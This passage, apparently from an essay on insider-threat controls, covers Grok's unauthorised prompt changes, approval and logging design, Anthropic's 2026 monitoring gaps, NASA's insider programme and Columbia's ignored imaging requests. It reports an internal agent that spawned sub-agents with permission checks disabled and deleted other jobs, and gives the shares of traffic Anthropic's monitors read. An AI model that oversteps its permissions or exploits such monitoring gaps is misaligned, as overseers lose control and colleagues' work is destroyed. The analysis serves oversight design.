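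xAI left out a good deal. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, notes that the company disclosed neither how the change was made nor who made it. Grok itself told users that its prompt had ordered it to accept the genocide narrative as real, but a language model's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, because it can invent them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

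For anyone designing controls, how the review was bypassed matters more than who bypassed it. Somebody with administrator rights might have switched off the review for one change, or edited the live prompt directly and left the reviewed file untouched. A colleague might have approved the change without reading it, or somebody senior might have told the reviewer to let it through. Locking down administrator accounts would stop an administrator from switching off the review, but not a senior person from pressuring the reviewer. Unless outsiders know which happened, they can't judge whether xAI's remedies fitted the problem.

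According to IT-Online, the company promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers from Grok that the automated systems had missed.

Less than two months later, Grok failed again after xAI had given it new instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that one of these instructions was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That day Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the model itself. The update had restored discarded instructions, including one to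 match the tone of the post Grok was answering and another not to fear offending people. Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours.

xAI kept the first promise, at least that summer. It published the prompts, and reporters found the July instructions there. In mid-July it announced a further correction, after Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and posted that too. But publication covers only the text a company puts in the public file. According to xAI, the instructions behind the antisemitic posts came from old code that was not supposed to be running, so a member of the public who had read every published line would not have known they were active.

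The second promise is harder to judge because xAI did not say who approved the July update, or whether a reviewer saw that it brought back the old instructions. A reviewer may well have approved the update without noticing them, because a change to surrounding software doesn't look like a prompt change even when it alters what the model reads. The access list in the shop example had a similar problem, because nobody thought of the returns policy as a channel. An approval rule should cover everything the model reads, and the simplest way to enforce that is to compare the complete assembled text before and after each update.

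Sixteen hours is a long time for a monitoring team that is always on duty, especially when the bad answers are public and thousands of people are complaining about them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the team did not yet exist, was slow to notice, or had no authority to switch Grok off.

### What unread approvals cost

Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation makes 10,000 changes a year and 20 of them are faulty. A second person who reads every change and spots 90% of the faults stops 18 and lets 2 through.

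Now suppose that reviewers approve 40% of changes without reading them. On average, 8 of the 20 faulty changes are among these, and all 8 go live. The reviewers read the other 12 and miss about one. About 9 faulty changes therefore go live, more than four times as many as before, although every change still has a second person's approval on record.

When faults are rare, reviewers can be expected to approve changes without reading them. Only one change in 500 is faulty here, so a reviewer who handles ten a day would see a fault about once every ten working weeks. Approving quickly almost never lets a fault through, and it pleases the colleague who is waiting.

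Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems, because each may assume that the other has read the change. If each reviewer reads 60% of changes and catches 90% of the faults in them, each catches 54% of all faults. Out of 20 faults, one reviewer would miss about 9, and two working independently would both miss about 4. If they rely on each other, the number missed rises back towards 9.

Reviewing fewer changes can work better. Suppose 15 of the 20 faults are among the 500 changes that affect something important, such as payments or safety instructions. If reviewers read all 500 properly, they miss 1.5 of those faults, and the 5 faults elsewhere go live without human review, making 6.5 in total. At five minutes a change, reading 500 takes about 42 hours, while reading 60% of 10,000 takes 500 hours. But somebody has to sort the changes correctly. At JPL in 1982, someone might easily have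 classed a battery adjustment as unimportant.

None of these rates apply to a deliberate insider, who will learn which colleague approves changes without reading them and send his to her near the end of the working day. Letting the software choose the reviewer makes this harder, as does occasionally adding a harmless, deliberately faulty change to the queue to see who notices. Staff tend to resent these tests if nobody has warned them.

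### Emergency access

Some actions can't wait for a second person. Designing emergency access for them mainly means deciding who may use it, what it lets them do, and how long they can act before someone else reviews what they're doing.

The person on call holds the emergency permission to act alone for that shift and loses it when the shift ends. Using it immediately alerts a second person, even if that person doesn't have to reply. The user records the reason at the time, because a reason written a week later tends to be influenced by what happened afterwards.

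The actions this route permits are more important. On a Friday night in the shop, Joan needs to be able to stop refunds or restore the last approved prompt, but she doesn't need to write a new one. Both actions put the agent into a state that somebody has already considered, so letting one person take them carries little risk. If the shop had offered her this route and she had still typed her own line to customers, an investigator would have learned something about her motive, or at least that the shop had explained its procedure badly.

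Stopping a system isn't always safe. The fatal instruction on Phobos 1 switched a system off. An insider could hurt the shop by pausing the agent on its busiest weekend, and the crew of a spacecraft depends on almost every system aboard. The organisation has to decide each system's safe state in advance. For a refund agent it may be a queue that human staff work through, and for a satellite it is usually a mode that keeps the solar panels pointed at the Sun and waits for instructions.

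A few hours would be a reasonable time limit for the shop. The emergency change lapses automatically unless a second person confirms it, and someone other than the user reviews the episode on the next working day. For a system that could do serious damage within minutes, the reviewer should join while the emergency is still under way. Viking's recovery shows why, since the team discovered the missing 256 bits only after sending useless commands on three separate days. The spacecraft was already silent, so taking an hour for an independent check would have done very little harm.

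The number of emergency changes is also worth watching. If one change in ten goes through the emergency route, either the normal route is too slow or people have found that the emergency route is easier.

### People who can overrule the reviewer

xAI's promise was that its employees would not be able to modify the prompt without review. It did not say whether the rule applied to Musk. Most approval systems have the same gap, because the people at the top can order a reviewer to agree, replace one who won't, or tell an administrator to change the settings.

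The settings are the easiest part to fix. Changing the list of approvers, or turning the approval requirement on or off, should itself require two people, and no executive needs administrator rights. A reviewer should not report to the person whose changes she reviews. An executive could still overrule her, but the software can record the decision under his name and send it to someone outside his control, such as a board committee.

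*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders most need to be constrained. In the past, people seizing power needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. Highly capable AI systems could do those people's work instead. Whoever writes the systems' instructions could make them loyal to one person, openly or in secret, and the head of an AI company or a government is better placed to do this than any junior employee. The paper recommends rules against AI helping anyone take power illegitimately, inspections of models for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent parties instead of one small group.

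Their scenario depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace a large part of an organisation. But a control that binds only junior staff already leaves out the people whose instructions have the widest effect and whom colleagues are least likely to challenge. Ordinary approval might not have stopped the July instruction about media bias. Nobody at xAI called it unauthorised, so a second signature would presumably have been easy to get.

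The main objection is that shared control slows urgent action. American nuclear procedure requires two officers to act together to launch a missile, but it lets the president give the order without anyone's consent, on the reasoning that an attack might leave only minutes to respond. Critics have said for decades that this puts the safeguard in the wrong place, because the crew could not start a war on its own authority.

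AI companies rarely face a deadline like that. The urgent action is nearly always to stop a model or restore an earlier version, which emergency access already lets one person do. Giving a model new instructions, removing its safeguards or giving it more powerful tools can usually wait an hour for a second person's approval. A company that expects exceptions can name them in advance, and an executive who needs one overnight can use the same emergency access as the on-call engineer, with the same review the next day.

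A more awkward objection is that a reviewer who can block the chief executive also has a good deal of power. She might hold up a safety fix out of caution or spite, and if she is meant to be independent, the board can't dismiss her as easily as it can dismiss him. Having several possible reviewers helps, as long as the executive can't keep asking until one says yes. The software can discourage repeated asking by showing each reviewer the earlier refusals. But whoever can rewrite the company's rules can also remove the requirement for a second person, and only people outside the company, such as a regulator or an evaluator free to publish, could impose consequences for that.

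## Recording what insiders do and checking the records

Requiring approval stops a bad change before it goes live. It does not stop someone with legitimate access from reading or copying a file, and it has to let emergency changes through. In those cases the organisation depends on someone reading a record of what happened.

### What a log entry has to hold

An audit log needs to record who took each action, what they did, which system they did it to, when, and who approved it. A log can have a field for each of these and still be useless. The table shows two entries the shop might hold for Joan's Friday evening change to the refund agent.

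| Field | Poor entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Person | admin | Joan's own account, on her work laptop |
| Action | Prompt updated | The old text and the new text, in full |
| Target | Refund agent | Live prompt of the refund agent, version 41 |
| Time | 9:40 | Friday 6 March, 21:40:07 UTC |
| Approval | (blank) | None given, emergency access not used |

The first field causes the most trouble. If four engineers share an account called "admin", an investigator can't tell from the log which of them typed the line. Software that acts for people creates the same problem, so if Joan asks a coding agent to edit the prompt, the entry needs to include both the agent's account and Joan's name.

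The log should also cover actions that change nothing. Copying a model's weights doesn't alter the model, so a log of changes alone would miss the theft. The log should include refused attempts too, because if someone tried five times last week to open a file outside their job, it is worth asking them why.

How long an organisation keeps records should depend on how long problems take to surface. A log deleted after 90 days is no help with a fault discovered after a year. Short entries like Joan's cost almost nothing to store, so an organisation can keep them for several years. Full transcripts of conversations with a model are bulkier and more sensitive, since they may contain customers' details or an employee's private worries, and they are an attractive target for theft. There are good reasons to delete them sooner, but the organisation then can't consult them if a problem surfaces later.

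### Keeping the log away from the people in it

Joan is an ordinary user, so stopping her from editing the log is easy. Stopping the administrator who runs the logging system is harder, because he could delete an entry, reword it, or switch logging off at 9:39 and back on at 9:45. Taking away that power also benefits honest administrators, because if a record goes missing they can show that they had no way to remove it.

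The usual solution is to copy each log entry within seconds to a second system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A different team runs that system and has no access to the prompts or weights. Switching logging off then takes two people and is itself recorded.

Software can also make tampering visible. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters a word in entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with entry 501. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so somebody outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash each day. The recalculated hashes would not match those copies. Hashes can't be used to restore the original entry or to detect events that nobody logged.

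To catch interactions missing from its own log, the organisation needs a second record from another source. Many spacecraft count the commands they accept and send the total back with their other data. If the control centre logged 40 commands during a shift and the spacecraft counted 41, somebody needs to find the unlogged one. An AI company can similarly compare the computing time its models used with the transcripts it holds.

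Somebody outside the team should read the log regularly. Joan's manager is a poor choice as the only reader, since he had told her to leave the refund problem alone. The organisation should also log readers' searches, because a manager could use the records of who has been talking to whom to find out which of his staff complained. The log should cover only the organisation's own systems. Searching someone's personal phone belongs in an investigation with its own rules.

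### How Anthropic lost eleven months of records

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, describes how a log for the human-feedback platforms stopped without anybody noticing. About 50,000 contractors on these platforms worked for eleven months without the filters against biological weapons and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The filters are classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation and block it if it appears to help with such a weapon. They normally also record what they flag so that someone can review it. According to The Next Web, a software setting intended only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording on these platforms. Anthropic said that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

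The filters' failure to record conversations made their failure to block them hard to find. If the filters had kept recording, a reviewer would have seen a growing list of conversations that should have been blocked. Instead the list was empty, as it would have been if everyone had followed the rules.

Separate settings for the control and its log would have prevented this. An alert when the log stayed empty would also have helped. Some of these contractors were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get a model to misbehave, so the classifiers should have flagged something most weeks. A company can also send a daily test message that is certain to trigger the filter and check that it appears in the log. Either the alert or the daily test would probably have exposed the gap within days.

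Screening contractors was no substitute for recording what they did and checking the records. Anthropic says in a footnote that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

### What the later review can show

Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it instructed Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to check every message people sent on the platforms during the period and flag harmful biological content. The totals below come from The Next Web and from Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a French report on the same disclosure. The 378 is calculated from their figures by subtraction.

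| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All of them |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations that could be put to either harmless or harmful use. The 1,197 are transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges. One transcript can contain many exchanges, so dividing the first number by the second would not give a rate of suspicious use.

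This is decent evidence against crude misuse on a large scale. If hundreds of contractors had openly asked for help with a pathogen, Sonnet 5 would presumably have flagged many more than 62 transcripts outside the exercises. Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company reasons that serious help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

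The review is much weaker evidence about a careful insider. A classifier misses some of what it looks for, and a person who knew the subject could ask about each step in innocent-sounding terms. If the review judged transcripts one at a time, it could also miss someone who spread a project over many short conversations. Transcripts also don't show what people did with the answers.

The way Anthropic sorted the flagged transcripts is a bigger problem. Staff read all the flagged transcripts from ordinary contractors but only 30 of the 378 from red-teaming, which was the role Anthropic thought a hostile applicant could have obtained and is also the best cover for asking dangerous questions. If 35 of those 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 35 about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week, which seems little extra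 work after eleven months.

Most of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams were surely legitimate testing, but employees are insiders too, and where a transcript came from doesn't show why its author wrote it. To clear the transcripts, reviewers need to match each one to an approved piece of work, which is what the approval field in a log is for.

The reviewers were partly lucky to have transcripts at all. The blogger reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. If the contractor platforms had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the review could have covered only the final month.

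Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. Its February Risk Report had left out the feedback platforms, and it retrospectively raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk at that time from very low to low.

### The contractors' API key

A second incident on the feedback platforms was the theft of the API key that let a few contractors use Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic blocked this access the day it learned of the problem, and nobody took model weights, reached customer data or got into the company's core networks.

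Anthropic contained the problem 90 minutes after an outsider got in touch, but the route had been open for several weeks by then. An organisation that measures only its response time will look excellent in a case like this, so it should also record how long after the first misuse someone noticed, and who noticed.

A shared key also weakens the record, because the log may not show who used it. If each contractor had had a separate key, valid only for the models in their assignment, a request for Mythos Preview would have stood out immediately.

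At least one other public account describes unauthorised access to an unreleased Anthropic model that month. Rankiteo's *Incident Score*, an entry on a site that rates companies for cyber insurers, dates a breach to 20 April 2026 and attributes it to a compromised vendor, shared contractor accounts and API keys. It is probably the same event, because the month, the contractors and the type of credential all match. But the entry lists the breach as ongoing, which doesn't fit a 90-minute containment unless the entry is out of date, and nothing public firmly connects the two accounts. The evidence doesn't justify counting them as two separate breaches, or as definitely one.

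### How much of the record anyone reads

Anthropic also runs automated monitors over the use of its models inside the company. They look for misbehaviour by the model, but they could also detect misbehaviour by employees, because the transcripts include employees' instructions. The blogger's description of what the monitors cover follows the August report.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
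|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output only | All |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large effect, from common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Instructions and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

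For catching a human insider, the middle column matters as much as the last. A monitor that reads only the model's output may detect an agent copying files but miss that an employee told it to. Where monitors read instructions too, the chance of catching someone varies widely. If the software picks each conversation independently, someone who misuses a model in 100 conversations on the 0.2% row has about an 18% chance that a monitor reads at least one of them. On the 25% row, the chance is 94% after ten conversations.

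Reading by people is scarcer still. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. People found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

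An exemption from logging is a form of access. Like permission to edit the weights, it needs a named holder, an approver and an end date. Without those, it tends to outlast the reason for it, as the old instructions did here.

At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had since extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and had improved its view of what happens on individual machines. It also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic argued monitoring would reveal a model going badly wrong, yet found its models' intrusions into real websites only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

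### NASA's unclassified systems

NASA had a different gap. Its monitoring worked as intended but covered only a small part of the agency. A 2011 federal order requires American agencies to run insider threat programmes for their classified systems, which hold national security secrets. NASA's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined the agency's programme in *NASA's Insider Threat Program* (2022).

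The auditors were satisfied with NASA's handling of classified systems. NASA had started its programme in 2014, and by 2018 it had met all 26 of the government's minimum standards. It trained staff and used software to look for unusual activity on the classified network. The programme had one full-time government employee, and two contractors supported the monitoring.

But the programme did not cover NASA's unclassified systems, which are the vast majority and include many that hold high-value assets or critical infrastructure. A civil spacecraft's control system would normally be unclassified, so much of the agency's spacecraft commanding presumably fell outside the programme. NASA limited physical access to its most valuable assets but did not specifically monitor who opened unclassified data about them.

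The auditors also looked at elevated privileges, the extra permissions that let people install software on their own computers. NASA users requested these more than 12,000 times in three years, often for ordinary scientific work. They also let users alter or delete important data, and the auditors warned that harmful software could get in if nobody monitored what people install and where it comes from. An earlier OIG audit counted 1,103 cases of improper use of NASA's systems in 2020, up from 249 in 2017. The most common kind was failing to protect sensitive unclassified information, for example by sending it in an unencrypted email. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, and most of the people involved were probably careless rather than hostile.

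NASA was following the rules when it left out its unclassified systems, and other agencies commonly did the same. A few had gone further, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, which had included both classified and unclassified systems in 2020. NASA officials told the auditors that they would need more staff, technology and money to include both.

The OIG therefore recommended that NASA assess the insider risk to its unclassified systems and decide whether the programme should cover them. It also recommended a working group so that security, computing, procurement and personnel staff would talk to each other. NASA accepted both recommendations. According to FedScoop's *NASA agrees to insider threat risk assessment of unclassified systems*, it planned to assemble the assessment team by 1 December 2023, about 20 months after the audit. There is no clear public account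 of what the team concluded or whether the programme grew.

### Thirty innocent people for every three guilty

A wider programme would also watch many more people, nearly all of them innocent. Suppose an organisation has 3,000 staff, three of whom are misusing their access, and its monitoring software flags 90% of the people who misuse access and 1% of those who don't. It would flag about 30 innocent people and about three who are misusing their access.

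| Staff | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misusing access | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 2,997 not misusing access | 30 | 2,967 |

The software flags about 33 people, and about 3 of them are guilty. A manager who hears that the system is "90% accurate" may assume each flagged person is very probably a thief, when the chance is about one in twelve. Guilty people are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false flags than correct ones.

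If the organisation runs the check every month and the errors fall at random, about 340 innocent people, more than a tenth of the staff, will have been flagged at least once by the end of the year. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the software looks for unusual behaviour. It will keep flagging the engineer who works at night and the analyst whose job takes her into other teams' files. An employee gathering evidence of a danger will look much the same. The official guidance behind programmes like NASA's recommends using personnel records, which can reveal disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. Those records could also describe someone who has spent six months complaining about a real fault.

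A flag can do an employee a lot of harm before anyone questions them. If the organisation suspends their access before speaking to them, they can't work and colleagues will guess why. The suspicion may still affect a promotion after an investigator has cleared them. Staff who have seen this happen may avoid legitimate but unusual work, or stop using the official systems for anything sensitive, which makes the log less complete.

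Before anyone contacts the 33 people, a reviewer can do a quick second check by comparing their activity with approved requests and shift rotas. If this clears nine in ten of the innocent and wrongly clears one in ten of the guilty, about 3 innocent people and 2.4 guilty ones remain. An investigator can then talk to five or six people, knowing that about half of them have done nothing wrong.

Monitoring fewer people also reduces false flags. If all three culprits are among the 200 staff who can reach the model's weights, monitoring only those 200 produces about 2 false flags instead of 30. But the organisation has to guess correctly where the danger is, and Anthropic guessed wrong about its contractors in its February report.

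False alarms can make reviewers less careful, much as rare faults encourage people to approve changes unread. A reviewer who has cleared eleven innocent colleagues will find it easy to clear the twelfth person. Whether or not fatigue was the cause, Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long.

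### Checks by people outside the team

The team that runs the controls is badly placed to notice what it has left out, so organisations usually have internal auditors check for gaps. These auditors should report to the board or one of its committees, and should have no part in running the systems they examine.

To test a log, an auditor can pick 25 entries and check that each has a genuine approval. She can also pick 25 prompts, permissions or model versions now in use and look for the log entry that explains each one. The second test is more valuable because it can find changes that nobody recorded. She should also ask both security and finance for a list of every platform on which people use the models, since finance may have records of payments to the vendors who employed those 50,000 contractors.

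Anthropic tried a less familiar check on the part of its August report about misaligned models, which was to have a model review the draft. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It described the draft as candid overall, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had withheld an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model can read far more internal messages than a human auditor, but this review was hardly independent, because Anthropic made the model and chose what it could see.

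METR's review of the same part was independent but narrow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the company's wider offer of access to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can test whether its argument is coherent, but they can't discover a missing log that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can order an outside review of the whole report but had not done so by August.

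Governments have also begun to ask about internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developers propose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar summaries.

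These laws will cover few ordinary insider cases. California defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Its separate incident-reporting duty covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone is killed or injured. The contractors with the API key did not access the weights and apparently injured nobody, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report them.

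Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a more detailed report on each of their most capable models, including which versions they use internally and how the safeguards on those versions differ. Anthropic failed to ask a similar question about its feedback platforms. Signatories are also expected to have someone, such as a head of internal audit, give the board assurance about how the company manages its most serious risks. However, the code is written for models that companies put on the European market, so a model that stays inside the company, like the unreleased one Anthropic calls Model 2, may not need a report.

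All three regimes rely on what the company reports about itself, and none routinely gives officials the logs. If Anthropic had sent a regulator a summary of its February Risk Report, the summary would also have left out the feedback platforms, and the regulator would have had no reason to ask about them.

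## Giving staff an official way to object

A staff member may know about a gap that auditors and regulators have missed. What happens when that person speaks up determines whether anyone who can act on it finds out.

Suppose that the shop's refund agent really was charging customers, and that Joan had nobody to tell except the manager who wanted her to leave it alone. A working channel would have offered her five things:

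- Someone to tell who does not answer to her manager, since he may have caused the fault or approved it.
- A way to report without giving her name, and to answer follow-up questions without giving it. In a small team the details may identify her anyway.
- A date by which she will get an answer. A fault that takes customers' money every hour needs one the same day.
- A route to the board or a regulator, in case the answer is poor or the complaint is about the person who runs the company.
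- A written record of who decided what, and why. If Joan is wrong, the reasons may persuade her, and if she is right, nobody can later claim not to have known.

Some laws now oblige companies to provide a channel, but a company can comply with one that its staff don't trust.

### Three requests for a photograph

During the launch of the Space Shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had tried three times during the flight to get the military to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes their attempts day by day.

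The first request came from the analysts who study launch film. They saw the strike the day after launch but could not see what damage it had done. Their chair, Bob Page, therefore asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, about military images. According to a teaching case from NASA (2013), Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for such images. The teaching case dates his action to the fifth day of the flight, while the Board dates his call to the seventh, 22 January.

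The second request began with worried employees of United Space Alliance, a Shuttle contractor. On 21 January their manager, Bob White, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran Shuttle systems integration in Houston. Austin phoned a Defense Department office to ask what it would take to get a picture, and stressed that he was only gathering information.

The third came the same day from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers working out what the foam might have done. Their software, Crater, had been tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and they estimated this piece at about 1,200 cubic inches. They needed to know exactly where it had hit, because some parts of the wing were much more vulnerable than others. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed his own engineering manager, Paul Shack: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

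None of the three requests started on the official route. Rocha's team should have taken its request to the Mission Evaluation Room, which gave Mission Control engineering support, and then to the Mission Management Team, the senior managers responsible for the flight. The flight dynamics officer in Mission Control would then have asked the military. The team went through the engineering department instead, largely because neither group of managers was taking part in its work. Those managers had also never made the team a "Tiger Team", a status with its own procedures, so nobody in charge of the flight was directing the analysis.

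### How the requests failed

On the morning of 22 January, Hale phoned a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who began to arrange the imaging. The representative was not the designated contact, and Hale had not asked Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. He then tried to make the request official by asking a manager in Mission Control to have the flight dynamics officer submit it. Meanwhile, Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done.

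Ham asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and none knew of an official request. NASA cancelled its request at 8:30, within 90 minutes of making it. CBS News reported that Ham later said no engineer had approached her and she could not find out who wanted the images. The Board points out that she never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. Both accounts can be true, because the request had lost the names of the people who needed the pictures, and their reasons, by the time it reached Ham.

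Ham had other reasons too. Turning Columbia so that a camera could see the wing would have interrupted its science experiments. Managers thought earlier images had been poor, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military could now do. According to one person's notes, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. That was doubtful, because NASA engineers later worked out for the Board that a second Shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew, at considerable risk, if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

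The unofficial routes made this worse. Because Rocha's email went through the engineering department, Shuttle managers treated the images as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. When Ham looked for an official request and found none, she concluded that nobody required the images. The next day a NASA liaison officer thanked the military for its quick response, assured it that the Shuttle was in excellent shape, and asked it to spend nothing on future requests until someone had confirmed them through "official channels". The rule was reasonable, since the military can't redirect its cameras for every caller. But NASA corrected the breach of procedure without asking the engineers to resubmit their request through those channels.

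The debris team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. A manager told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the team what that meant, most members shrugged. The team needed images to find out whether the damage was serious, but managers wouldn't request them without evidence that it was.

Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January a member of the Mission Operations Directorate offered to take the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers would still say no.

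NASA had safety staff outside the Shuttle programme. One of them raised the imaging with Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, who said he would defer to Shuttle management. Having someone independent to receive objections is of little use if that person refers them back to the managers whose judgement is in doubt.

Regular meetings and complete minutes were also missing. The Mission Management Team met only five times in the 16-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings, so even a properly submitted request might have waited. On 24 January the team heard that the analysis showed no danger to the flight, but the official minutes of that meeting do not mention the debris.

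On 27 January, a manager gathered Rocha and several other engineers and asked whether they agreed that the foam posed no danger to the flight. They all said yes, but most of the structural engineers still wanted the photographs. A form that asked staff only whether they disagreed with the conclusion would have recorded no objection. A useful channel therefore has to accept "we don't know enough to say" as an objection.

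### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It recommended a technical authority independent of the Shuttle programme, with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who have a separate chain of command. A programme's chief engineer works beside its manager every day, but answers on technical matters to the chief engineer of the whole agency. The manager still runs the programme but can't waive a technical requirement that belongs to one of these authorities. If a decision leaves a crew in more danger, the technical authority has to agree that the risk is acceptable, and the crew or its representative has to consent. On Columbia, flight controllers told the commander and pilot about the strike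 only so that a reporter's question would not surprise them, and described it as "not even worth mentioning".

NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. Staff who think a decision is wrong can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions and reasons, then send the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go up as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency. Whoever decides the dispute records the decision and tells the dissenter.

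Formal dissent gives staff a route to the top and a written record, but not anonymity. That is a real weakness, because members of the debris team told investigators that they had expected ridicule if they contradicted the accepted view. No procedure can prevent ridicule, but formal dissent would have made going over Shack's head Rocha's next step under the rules instead of a breach of them.

People who won't give their names to their managers can use the NASA Safety Reporting System, which NASA created in 1987 after engineers had failed to stop the Challenger launch. A contractor receives each report, removes the name and sends the rest to the agency's safety office. The system already existed when Columbia flew, but a written report that passes through a contractor is a slow way to change a decision managers are making that morning. The system works better for hazards that will still exist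 a month later.

The 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule suggests that programme pressure can still affect safety decisions. NASA released a 311-page report on the flight in February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Scientific American quotes NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not hardware. He also said that NASA should have declared a serious mishap from the start. In ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), he blames the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule.

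People independent of the programme should be able to decide how a mishap is classified, so this is evidence against the reforms. It is much weaker evidence about formal dissent, because managers can influence a classification without anyone filing a dissent.

### Immunity in return for a report

People are especially reluctant to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The system offers people something in return for reporting their mistakes.

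The system followed a crash in December 1974, when an airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their employer, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA had no power over them, so it began receiving the reports instead.

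A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened on a form with a detachable strip that carries their name. NASA's analysts may call for more detail. They then remove the name from the report, return the strip with a date stamp, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot produces the strip and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension. The immunity has strict limits:

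- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Even then, the FAA waives only the penalty and can still record the violation. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

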